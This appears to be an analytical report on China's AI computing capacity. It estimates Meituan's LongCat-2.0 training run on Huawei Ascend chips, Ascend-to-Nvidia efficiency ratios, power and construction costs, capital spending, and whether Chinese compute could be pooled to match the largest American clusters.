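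Failures must have been frequent. If each chip caused interruptions as often as Llama 3's H100s did, a run on 50,000 chips would be interrupted about once an hour, or more than 800 times in 35 days. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan's team cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% by automating recovery and making it possible to add or remove chips during the run. The team also reported a 1.5-fold improvement in utilization. Neither figure has a baseline, so they don't show how reliable or efficient the cluster became. Tech Buzz China attributes the same two improvements to Huawei.

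Meituan says the run had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes. A loss spike is a sudden rise in the model's prediction errors, which can force developers to roll back to an earlier copy of the model and discard the training since then. Meituan's statement presumably doesn't rule out restarts after hardware faults.

### How long did the run take, and on which chips?

Meituan said pre-training took "more than a month" on just over 50,000 chips, 数智前线 reports. 杨 adds that the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day when running steadily. At 1 trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days. Tech Buzz China, which wrote that Meituan hadn't disclosed the duration, estimated 33 days.

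"Millions of accelerator-days" suggests a slightly longer run. gmt8press relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose sources put the number of chips between 50,000 and 60,000. Two million accelerator-days would take 40 days on 50,000 chips, or 33 days on 60,000. All these figures fit a run of about five or six weeks, though nearly all of them come from Meituan.

They also imply that the cluster lost little time. If the run took 40 days and the steady rate was 1 trillion tokens a day, it was productive about 88% of the time, better than the 40–75% Cunningham assumed. A higher steady rate would mean more lost time.

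Meituan hasn't named the chip. Shen reported that the company acknowledges using Huawei's communication library, HCCL, and 数智前线's sources say the chips were Ascends. Analysts disagree about which Ascend. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says people commonly infer that it was the 910C. Tech Buzz China thinks the older 910B is more likely, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. The 910B has 64 GB, while the 910C has 128 GB.

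The size of Meituan's superpods suggests that the chips were 910Cs instead. Each superpod contains up to 48 machines with eight chips each, or 384 chips in total, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. A 910C contains two processor dies with 64 GB of memory each, so Meituan may have counted each die as a separate accelerator, which would fit both clues. In that case, its cluster had about 25,000 complete 910Cs.

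The run's efficiency is another way to compare these possibilities. To do 10^25 FLOP in 33 to 40 days, each of 50,000 accelerators would have to average 58 to 70 trillion operations per second.

| If each accelerator was | Memory | Rated 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Share of rated speed delivered | Cluster size, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 280–400 | 14–25% | 14,000–20,000 |
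| An Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 780–800 | 7–9% | 38,000 |
| One die of a 910C | 64 GB | 390–400 | 14–18% | 19,000 |

These shares include time lost to failures. If the cluster had 50,000 complete 910Cs, the run would have been very inefficient, and the memory clue wouldn't fit. The other two possibilities are hard to distinguish. In either case, Meituan would have got at least as much out of its chips, relative to their rated speed, as Reflection AI did with Beam, and the cluster would be equivalent to fewer than about 20,000 H100s. In early 2025, xAI was already reporting jobs on 150,000 H100s.

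Meituan's rate of 1 trillion tokens a day is about 230 tokens per second for each accelerator, close to the average of about 240 for Pangu Ultra MoE's chips. The comparison is rough because the two models require different amounts of computation per token, but it suggests that Meituan's figures are realistic and that an Ascend cluster can grow from 6,000 accelerators to 50,000 without losing much speed per chip.

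In November 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which builds on the earlier model and has the same number of parameters. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that Meituan again had to work around Chinese chips with less than 80 GB of memory. The company spread the model's stored data across chips instead of duplicating it, which made fine-tuning on long texts 86% faster per chip than its baseline. This is good evidence that post-training also works on these chips, but not that Meituan did a second pre-training run on the same scale.

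Meituan hasn't published the run's exact duration, cost, utilization, number of failures or the time lost to them, and no outside group has repeated or audited the run. But it very probably happened much as Meituan describes, because the company's figures agree with each other and with Huawei's earlier results, and anyone can download the model. LongCat-2.0 is weaker than the best American models, so the run doesn't show that developers can train a frontier model on Chinese chips.

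### Are four Huawei chips worth one of Nvidia's?

Liang compared 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 Nvidia chips, which implies a ratio of four to one. Tech Buzz China checked that ratio against the specifications of the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's GB300, and against Cunningham's model of how the systems perform in use.

| What is compared | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
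| Serving models, 950DT | 2.9–3.3 |
| Rated arithmetic in the same number format, 950DT | About 5 |
| Training large models, 910C or 950DT | 8–10 |

For serving models, the four-to-one ratio is fair, or even slightly unfavourable to Huawei, because generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is closest to Nvidia. Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. The older 910C uses about three times as much.

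The gap is wider for training because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. The estimate is eight to ten because a GB300 is rated about five times as fast, and Cunningham expects a cluster of GB300s to use nearly twice the share of its rated speed.

That second assumption may be generous to Nvidia. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 GB300s could train a model as large as Kimi K3, discussed below, in about five days, but they would have to average roughly 45% of their rated 16-bit speed after accounting for all lost time. Llama 3's training reached 41–43% before accounting for lost time. The five-day figure isn't impossible, because a developer training in 8-bit arithmetic could reach the same speed with about half the utilization.

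Actual runs suggest a smaller gap, at least when the Nvidia cluster is hard to run. Each of Reflection's Nvidia chips averaged about 280 trillion useful operations per second over all of Beam's pre-training. That is only four to five times as much as each of Meituan's accelerators, even though Meituan's cluster was eight times as large and probably used an older chip than the 950DT. Two runs of different models can't establish the ratio, but they show that it depends on the developer's engineering as well as the chips. A skilled American laboratory would probably get more out of Nvidia's chips than Reflection did.

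### Could Huawei's chips train a model like Kimi K3?

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is stronger than LongCat-2.0 and needs more computation. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Tech Buzz China estimated how long 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take to pre-train a model of this size.

The biggest unknown is the amount of training text, which Moonshot hasn't disclosed. Cunningham borrowed LongCat's 35 trillion tokens as a working assumption and arrived at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard formula gives slightly less:

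6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The published analysis doesn't explain the difference. Attention, which the formula leaves out, could account for it.

Cunningham's answer is about 49 days. It matches a calculation with 30% utilization, as in Huawei's Pangu run, and 75% productive time, the top of the range Cunningham used for LongCat. The rated speed has to be 500 trillion operations per second, half of what Epoch AI gives for the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic and therefore probably its 16-bit speed:

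2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (50,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 30% × 75%) ≈ 4.3 million seconds ≈ 49 days

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Time on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|
| None | 49 days |
| 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as the formula gives | 45 days |
| Productive time of 40% | 93 days |
| Twice as much training text | 99 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization | 25 days |

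Cunningham's own range for the run is 33 to 146 days. At the slow end, the cluster would deliver less than 8% of its rated speed. Under the main assumptions, a smaller cluster of about 27,000 chips could still finish the run in 90 days.

Obtaining 50,000 950DTs looks feasible, but not immediately. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026, so 50,000 would be roughly a sixth of the year's output. But the chip was not due until the fourth quarter, and DeepSeek wants 160,000 for inference. No one has yet described a large pre-training run on 950DTs, so the 30% utilization figure comes from a different chip and a much smaller cluster.

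If the final run is a fifth of the project's computation, the whole project would take 50,000 chips about eight months. Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of this class, available for much of a year, could support a mostly Chinese programme on the scale of K3.

Matching American runs would be much harder. At the same efficiency, those 50,000 chips would need about three years to perform 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which 80,000 GB300s could do in 90 days at 35% utilization. K3 shows that a developer can build a strong model with much less computation than that, so Huawei's chips could be useful for training well before China can match the largest American clusters.

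### Which chips do Chinese laboratories prefer?

DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, according to Tech Buzz China. Based on the ratios in the previous table, a GB300 can do the work of about three 950DTs when serving customers and eight to ten when training. A developer with both kinds of chip therefore gets the most from them by training on Nvidia and serving on Huawei, even if it has plenty of Ascends.

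Habit and time pressure also affect which chips a company uses. 数智前线 suggests that DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia for V4 because it was racing to reach the frontier and already had the software and chips it needed. Meituan was under less pressure to have the best model and more worried about losing its supply of foreign chips. It had also worked closely with Huawei for years, and is one of the largest internet companies buying Ascend chips.

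There is less evidence of large models being trained on Chinese chips other than Huawei's. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.1 on processors from its own chip unit, Kunlunxin, which started up a cluster of 34,000 chips in April 2025, but much less is public about that training than about LongCat's. A large internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told 数智前线 that it used them for inference, not for training large models. Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, helped train a robotics model on a cluster of about 1,000 of its chips, but the model has only 8 billion parameters.

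The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance were all trying to depend less on American chips for training in mid-2026, when they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad with few restrictions. The November rule makes relying on rented Nvidia clusters much riskier, which gives these companies a stronger reason to accept the extra time and engineering that training on Ascends requires.

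## Do electricity, construction or money hold China back?

Electricity is the input China has most of. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). That year it added more than three times France's total generating capacity. The government wants to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, or 300 GW a year. Two thirds of that is due to come from renewables, and wind and solar plants run at full output only part of the time. Even so, the planned additions are far larger than the demand from any single AI site. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest in the world, has a power capacity of about 1.2 GW.

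American developers have a harder time getting power to a site than Chinese developers do. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China.

### How much power would a matching site need?

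OpenAI's Abilene site already has about 400,000 GB300-class chips, and its computing equipment has a capacity of 824 MW. That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. The figure for Meta's Prometheus, which has only B300s, is about 2.2 kilowatts.

Huawei's chips use less power each, but a site would need many more of them. Horinger has 170 MW for 113,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip. Epoch AI derived this figure from the site's cooling equipment, and Huawei's own specification for its CloudMatrix system gives almost the same result. Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building implies about 1.8 kW per chip for the newer Ascend 950DT.

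The table adds 25% for cooling and other overheads, the official Chinese figure for new large data centres in 2025. It uses an illustrative electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for every site, so that only the chips differ.

| Chips | Number | Power per chip | Computing equipment | Whole site | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 class | 400,000 | 2.06 kW | 0.8 GW | 1.0 GW | $0.45 billion |
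| Ascend 910C, same rated speed | 1.33 million | 1.5 kW | 2.0 GW | 2.5 GW | $1.1 billion |
| Ascend 950DT, same rated speed | 2.0 million | 1.8 kW | 3.6 GW | 4.5 GW | $2.0 billion |
| Either Ascend, same training speed | 3.2–4.0 million | 1.5–1.8 kW | 4.8–7.2 GW | 6–9 GW | $2.6–3.9 billion |

The last row uses Cunningham's estimate that training takes eight to ten Ascends for every GB300, which may be too pessimistic about Huawei. The 950DT does worse than the older 910C here because it is slower in 16-bit arithmetic. The 950DT's energy use is much closer to the GB300's when serving customers.

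A site with 910Cs would use about 0.2% of China's electricity, and the Abilene site uses about 0.2% of America's. China's lead in generation therefore cancels out the extra power that 910Cs need. Even at the high end of the range in the last row, the site would use less than 1% of China's electricity.

Delivering that much power to one place is harder than generating it. A 2.5 GW site would need almost three times the average power used by all data services in Ulanqab in early 2026, though Envision's campus there is designed for more than 2 GW.

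### Does cheap power make up for less efficient chips?

Cheaper electricity can nearly offset the running cost of the 910C site's higher power use. The two sites would have equal electricity bills if the 910C site paid about 41% as much per kilowatt-hour as the Nvidia site. If both paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Chinese operator would spend about $650 million more a year on electricity.

That is a small sum next to the cost of the site. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt, which would make a 2 GW site cost about $76 billion. If the equipment lasted five years, that would be about $15 billion a year, some 14 times the electricity bill. The cost per megawatt is almost identical at every stage of Horinger's construction, so Epoch AI seems to have applied a standard rate, and the real price of Ascend chips could be quite different.

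The exact price of electricity therefore has little effect on whether such a site is affordable. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $220 million a year. If a local government halved the 5-cent price for data centres with Chinese chips, the operator would save about $550 million a year.

Because its chips are less efficient, the 910C site would also need more than twice as much cooling equipment, electrical gear and floor space as Abilene, which adds to its cost. It would need more 910Cs than Huawei had sold in total by the end of March 2026, and cheap electricity wouldn't reduce that number.

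### Who builds faster?

China has a reputation for fast construction, but its best-documented AI sites have gone up more slowly than the fastest American ones.

| Site | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Converting a factory and starting 100,000 chips | About 4 months, according to xAI |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | One new building | About 5 months |
| Huawei Wuhu | One building, until fully operational | About 18 months |
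| Huawei Horinger, first building | From clearing the land to operation | 20 months |
| Huawei Horinger, average | From starting the shell to near-full operation | About 2 years |

Elon Musk's companies build unusually fast, so the comparison overstates how fast the United States builds. Other American projects, such as Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion, have fallen far behind schedule. But Abilene went from four working buildings to eight between June and November 2026, adding more computing power in five months than Horinger and the VNET campus in Ulanqab have combined.

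The Horinger images suggest that construction crews aren't the main cause of delay there. Two buildings were structurally complete in February 2025, though one still needed some cooling towers. The other was operating by June, but the one that needed cooling towers didn't show signs of full operation until May 2026, nearly 15 months after its shell was finished. Late cooling equipment or a lack of chips could explain this delay, but the images can't show which. Other Chinese projects, such as the western half of VNET's campus, are slow well before chip installation.

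A two-year building time matters less while chips are scarce. The chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.6 GW of power for computing, assuming 1.5 kW for each 910C and 1.8 kW for each 950-series chip. The IEA counted 28 GW of data centre capacity in China at the end of 2025, though much of it was built for ordinary servers and can't cool dense racks of AI chips.

### How does Chinese spending compare?

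Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this goes into AI data centres and their equipment. The total excludes Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, and SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2.

Chinese companies publish less, so the next table combines a reported plan with two extrapolations, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

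| Company | 2026 capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Company forecast |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Company forecast |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Company forecast |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Company forecast |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion | Reported plan |
| Tencent | About $37 billion | First nine months, with the third quarter repeated |
| Alibaba | About $35 billion | June and September quarters, doubled |

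The three Chinese companies' spending comes to about $142 billion, a fifth of the American total and close to the $139 billion that *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) gives for China's tech giants. The four American companies spent more than that in the third quarter alone.

Chinese spending is rising quickly from a low base. 李 (2026) reported in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 179% from a year earlier. ByteDance plans to spend more than double what it spent in 2025. In May, Feng (2026) had reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company planned a much smaller increase, with a growing share of the budget going to Chinese chips.

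This is straining their finances. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34 billion yuan in the September quarter, and it sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. It expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028 (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Tencent's free cash flow was negative 69 billion yuan, but this included about 86 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power.

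Lenders and investors still seem willing to provide money. ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and got commitments for $29.6 billion, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026).

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 million per megawatt, installing all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would cost roughly $100 billion. The three companies' combined budgets would cover that, although they also have to pay for ordinary servers and overseas projects. Chip supply therefore limits the largest companies more than money does. Alibaba's warning that it might scale back its building plans came with the change in export rules, not with a funding problem. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said advanced computing power was less available whether the company rented it abroad or built its own, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

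Money is more of a constraint for the independent laboratories. Stan reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." A laboratory that has to rent its chips competes with the giants that own them, and rents rise when chips are scarce, so DeepSeek's shortages of chips and money are partly the same problem.

Money also isn't ByteDance's only constraint. Its co-founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI staff that the company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030. He said the company's pre-training data was several orders of magnitude smaller than that of its leading rivals, according to 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026).

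### What do the state's targets amount to?

In September 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its five-year plan for the communications sector. The plan sets a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent" computing power by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second.

The ministry doesn't say which number format its target assumes. A chip's rated speed roughly doubles each time the format halves the number of bits, so the same target could mean very different numbers of chips.

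| If the target counts | H100-equivalents | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 9.9 million | 20 million |
| 8-bit operations | 5.0 million | 10 million |
| 4-bit operations | 2.5 million | 5 million |

The total could be even lower if it mixes formats or includes the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise. Even the highest figure, which covers all of China in 2030, is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

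The official count seems generous. Capacity reached 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). In 16-bit arithmetic, that increase would equal 1.4 million H100s, more than all Chinese designers together are likely to produce in 2026. Either many foreign chips made up the difference, or officials also counted faster formats or older equipment.

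An earlier plan raises the same doubt. In 2023, the government set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS of computing power of all kinds by 2025, with 35% of it for AI, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI portion of the target was about 105 exaFLOPS, and the reported result was 15 times as high. China built a great deal in those two years, but a gap that large suggests officials also changed what they counted.

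China's capacity has to grow by about 37% a year from the 2,450 exaFLOPS reported for July 2026 to meet the 2030 target. Officials have just reported much faster growth than that, so China may well meet the target in official figures without narrowing its capacity gap with the United States.

The investment figure is even less informative about AI. The plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure over five years, compared with 3.7 trillion in the previous five. This is spending by telecom carriers and larger internet companies, not a state budget for AI, and the total also covers mobile networks, fibre and satellites. If ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba kept spending at their 2026 rate, they alone would exceed it. The ministry must define investment more narrowly than the companies do, or it didn't expect them to spend so much.

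The part of the plan most relevant to training may be its call for clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, though it sets no number of clusters and no dates. The plan also directs data centres to do more to support Chinese chips, but includes no subsidy for buying them. Its practical help is securing land and electricity and encouraging banks to lend, and neither land nor electricity is what Chinese developers lack most.

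### Could American power shortages let China catch up?

OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI if the "electron gap" with China persists. Musk has predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk's companies want permission to build power plants and data centres faster, so their warnings call for some caution. Still, their reasoning is partly right, because American companies would lose some of the benefit of having more chips if they couldn't plug them all in.

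So far, power shortages have slowed American growth without stopping it. Companies have avoided some of the wait for grid power by using gas turbines and gas plants at or near their sites, as at Colossus 2 and Prometheus. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity, but by only $5 billion, or 3%. The United States had 52 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, nearly twice as much as China, and the IEA expects 100 GW by 2030, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The credit rating agency Moody's expects the gap in installed computing capacity to widen because American companies are spending so much more.

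Even if American construction stopped altogether, all the chips Huawei is projected to make with Chinese memory in 2028 wouldn't match Colossus 2 alone. A US power shortage would give China time, but the rate at which it could make or import chips would still limit its progress.

Electricity would become an advantage if China solved its memory problem. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in a year. At the 910C's efficiency, these chips would need 24 to 36 GW for the computing equipment alone, as much as all of China's data centres had at the end of 2025. American chips with the same rated speed would need 10 to 15 GW. China plans to add 300 GW of generating capacity each year, so it could probably supply 24 to 36 GW more easily than the United States could supply 10 to 15 GW.

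## How is Chinese computing power divided, and could it be pooled for one run?

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a December report for the Institute for Progress, projects that the five leading Chinese AI developers will average about 130,000 B300-equivalents each at the end of 2026, while the top five American developers will average 1.37 million. A single developer with every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent would have only about as much computing power as one or two of those American developers. But a training run needs only part of a country's chips, so China could get closer to the largest American runs by concentrating its chips on one run.

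### How much computing power do Chinese companies have in total?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, before the US rules changed, adds up chips from four sources.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
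| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers publish accounts. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which have 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The estimate for smuggled chips comes from a simulation that drew 200,000 times from ranges of plausible values. News of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimate for rented chips comes from a similar simulation.

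A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. It reached nearly the same total, and the two authors compared notes only after finishing. This suggests the total is at least the right order of magnitude, but both estimates involve so many guesses that they could have agreed by chance.

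Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

The total has grown since then. If one million chips are rented and they make up 30% of the total, the share Sigrid Wang gives, the total would be about 3.3 million at the end of 2026. With the higher December estimate of 1.7 million rented chips, it would be 5.7 million. These totals are equivalent to 1.3 to 2.2 million B300s, or 1 to 1.6 times what Pilz and Khan project for the average leading American developer. In May, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cited a similar estimate, that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

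### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the national ratio range from 3 to 1 up to 11 to 1, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Date | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Projection for the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 | Number of chips, whatever their speed |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 7 to 1 | Computing power by location, since 2022 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 12, 2026 | 7 to 1 | Computing capacity |
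| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Computing power |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | 11 to 1 | Computing power by location |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | 8 to 1 | Computing power by user |

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones. That ratio, about three to one, is low because the paper counts an H20 the same as a much faster chip. Only Pilz and Khan's estimates date from after the November rule change.

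Pilz and Khan's two ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts for Malaysia by location and for China by user. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power at home and the United States has 1,100. If the American total stays the same, a ratio of 8 to 1 by user means that Chinese companies use about 137 units, 37 of them rented abroad. Those 37 units are 27% of what they use, close to Wang's 30%. The November rule puts these rented chips at risk. If Chinese companies lost all of them, the ratio by user would rise to about 11 to 1.

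Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has a large enough lead in computing power to slow its AI research. Both arguments rely on these ratios. Epoch AI's database, which estimates national shares from customs records, also shows a large American lead. Its ratio is lower than Pilz and Khan's, possibly because the newest chips go overwhelmingly to American sites and Pilz and Khan's figures run to the end of the year.

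### How much does each developer have?

The next table combines Pilz and Khan's projections with estimates for a year earlier from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five American developers | 3.5 million | 1.37 million | End of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 690,000 | End of 2025 |
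| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 630,000 | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 470,000 | End of 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 390,000 | End of 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 240,000 | End of 2025 |
| ByteDance Seed | 890,000 | 350,000 | End of 2026 |
| Average of five Chinese developers | 330,000 | 130,000 | End of 2026 |
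| DeepSeek | 89,000 | 35,000 | End of 2026 |

Pilz and Khan's 80% range for the ratio between the two averages is 6:1 to 18:1. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, slightly more than the Chinese average for the end of 2026. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, which is more than DeepSeek will have at the end of 2026.

Computing power is divided unevenly among the five Chinese developers. Together they have about 650,000 B300-equivalents, and Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, has more than half. If Seed and DeepSeek have the amounts projected, the other three average less than 90,000. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's computing power at only about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. That is close to the gap with Seed, since the American average is 3.9 times Seed's computing power, but it is 39 times DeepSeek's.

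Seed's position also depends heavily on the United States. If the cluster ByteDance shares with Oracle has reached the expected 250,000 B300-equivalents and Seed uses all of it, that one site provides about 70% of Seed's computing power. The site's operator may need a US licence to keep serving ByteDance.

DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips, which its founder equated to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, would make up about a ninth of its projected total. Most of the rest is probably Nvidia chips, unless Huawei delivered many more in the second half of the year.

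### What would it take to match the largest American clusters?

On paper, a cluster of 400,000 GB300-class chips equals 1.01 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to equal 880,000. In practice the comparison is worse for China, because Cunningham estimates that training takes eight to ten Ascends for every GB300. The table shows what China would need to match the full cluster and one a tenth as large. It assumes a 90-day run at 35% utilization on the American side, with no lost time.

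| | 400,000 GB300s | 40,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in 90 days | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100-equivalents on paper | 1.01 million | 101,000 |
| Share of Huawei's 2026 output, by rated speed | 115% | 11.5% |
| Ascends needed for the same training speed | 3.2–4.0 million | 320,000–400,000 |
| Time to make them, counting only chips with HBM | 4.3–5.3 years | 5–6 months |

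The last row uses Huawei's 2026 rate of about 750,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a year.

At that training ratio, all the Ascends in existence wouldn't match the full cluster. ChinaTalk's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, Cottier and Bye's 907,000 910Cs and Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips for 2026 add up to about 3 million. That total counts some chips twice, and many of them are slower than the 910C or lack HBM.

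Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI, because it can use four or ten times as many chips. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he said, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Cunningham thinks training does take about ten times as many chips. But to match the largest American clusters, China would need 4 million chips, which Huawei won't be able to make for years.

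Foreign chips would help, but not enough. The legal and smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count add up to about 910,000 H100-equivalents, spread across many owners and several chip generations. ChinaTalk also questions how well smuggled chips would work in a large cluster, because Nvidia wouldn't service them. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are more promising because they are all the same model and would, on paper, provide almost 60% of the computing power needed.

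A run a tenth as large is feasible. VNET's Ulanqab campus has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, which is nominally enough. But at Cunningham's ratio, the run would need 2 to 2.5 times as many Ascends as the campus probably has. The campus could still finish the run alone in about 6 to 7.5 months if its network can connect all the chips for one job.

In Meituan's LongCat-2.0 run, each accelerator averaged 58 to 70 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed, completing 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 27 times the computation LongCat-2.0 needed, would take 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators, or 250,000 to 300,000 complete 910Cs if Meituan counted each processor die separately. That is slightly fewer than Cunningham's ratio implies.

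ByteDance may not need anyone else's chips for a run on the equivalent of 40,000 GB300s, because Seed's projected total is nearly nine times that. On paper, Seed would come within about 12% of the full 400,000-chip cluster if it could use all its chips on one job. But its chips are at different sites, and it needs many of them for experiments and customers. The average American developer would need 29% of its chips for a 400,000-chip run. The same share would give Seed about 100,000 B300-equivalents and DeepSeek about 10,000.

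### Who could concentrate the chips?

In the CSIS paper, Barath Harithas makes the main argument for pooling, which is that China needs to give at least one laboratory enough chips to match American laboratories, but doesn't need as many chips in total as the United States. On this view, China could match clusters of 100,000 chips and probably keep up as they grew to 300,000 to 500,000, but would fall behind once a single model needed millions.

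The first part of the argument is right. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, so a country with less can still build competitive ones. But Harithas's forecast counts chips without adjusting for speed. More than half of China's chips in the projection were versions Nvidia had slowed down for China, including the H20. A cluster of 400,000 H20s would have the rated speed of only about 24,000 B300s. China could therefore match the largest American clusters in chip count much more easily than in computing power.

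The Chinese government has several ways to direct chips. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the government created in 2023, and a group that approves chip industry mergers and directs research money to technologies China lacks. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the Chinese state can concentrate resources on very large tasks, and that the leaders of AI companies remember how it treated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. They would find it hard to refuse an order to share their chips.

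Huawei, which makes most Chinese-designed AI chips, could concentrate them more simply by choosing who gets new ones, as it reportedly did when it allocated 16,000 to DeepSeek. Sending new chips straight from the factory to one site would avoid moving servers or connecting distant data centres. To match 40,000 GB300s, Huawei would have to send one customer about half of the HBM chips it makes in 2026.

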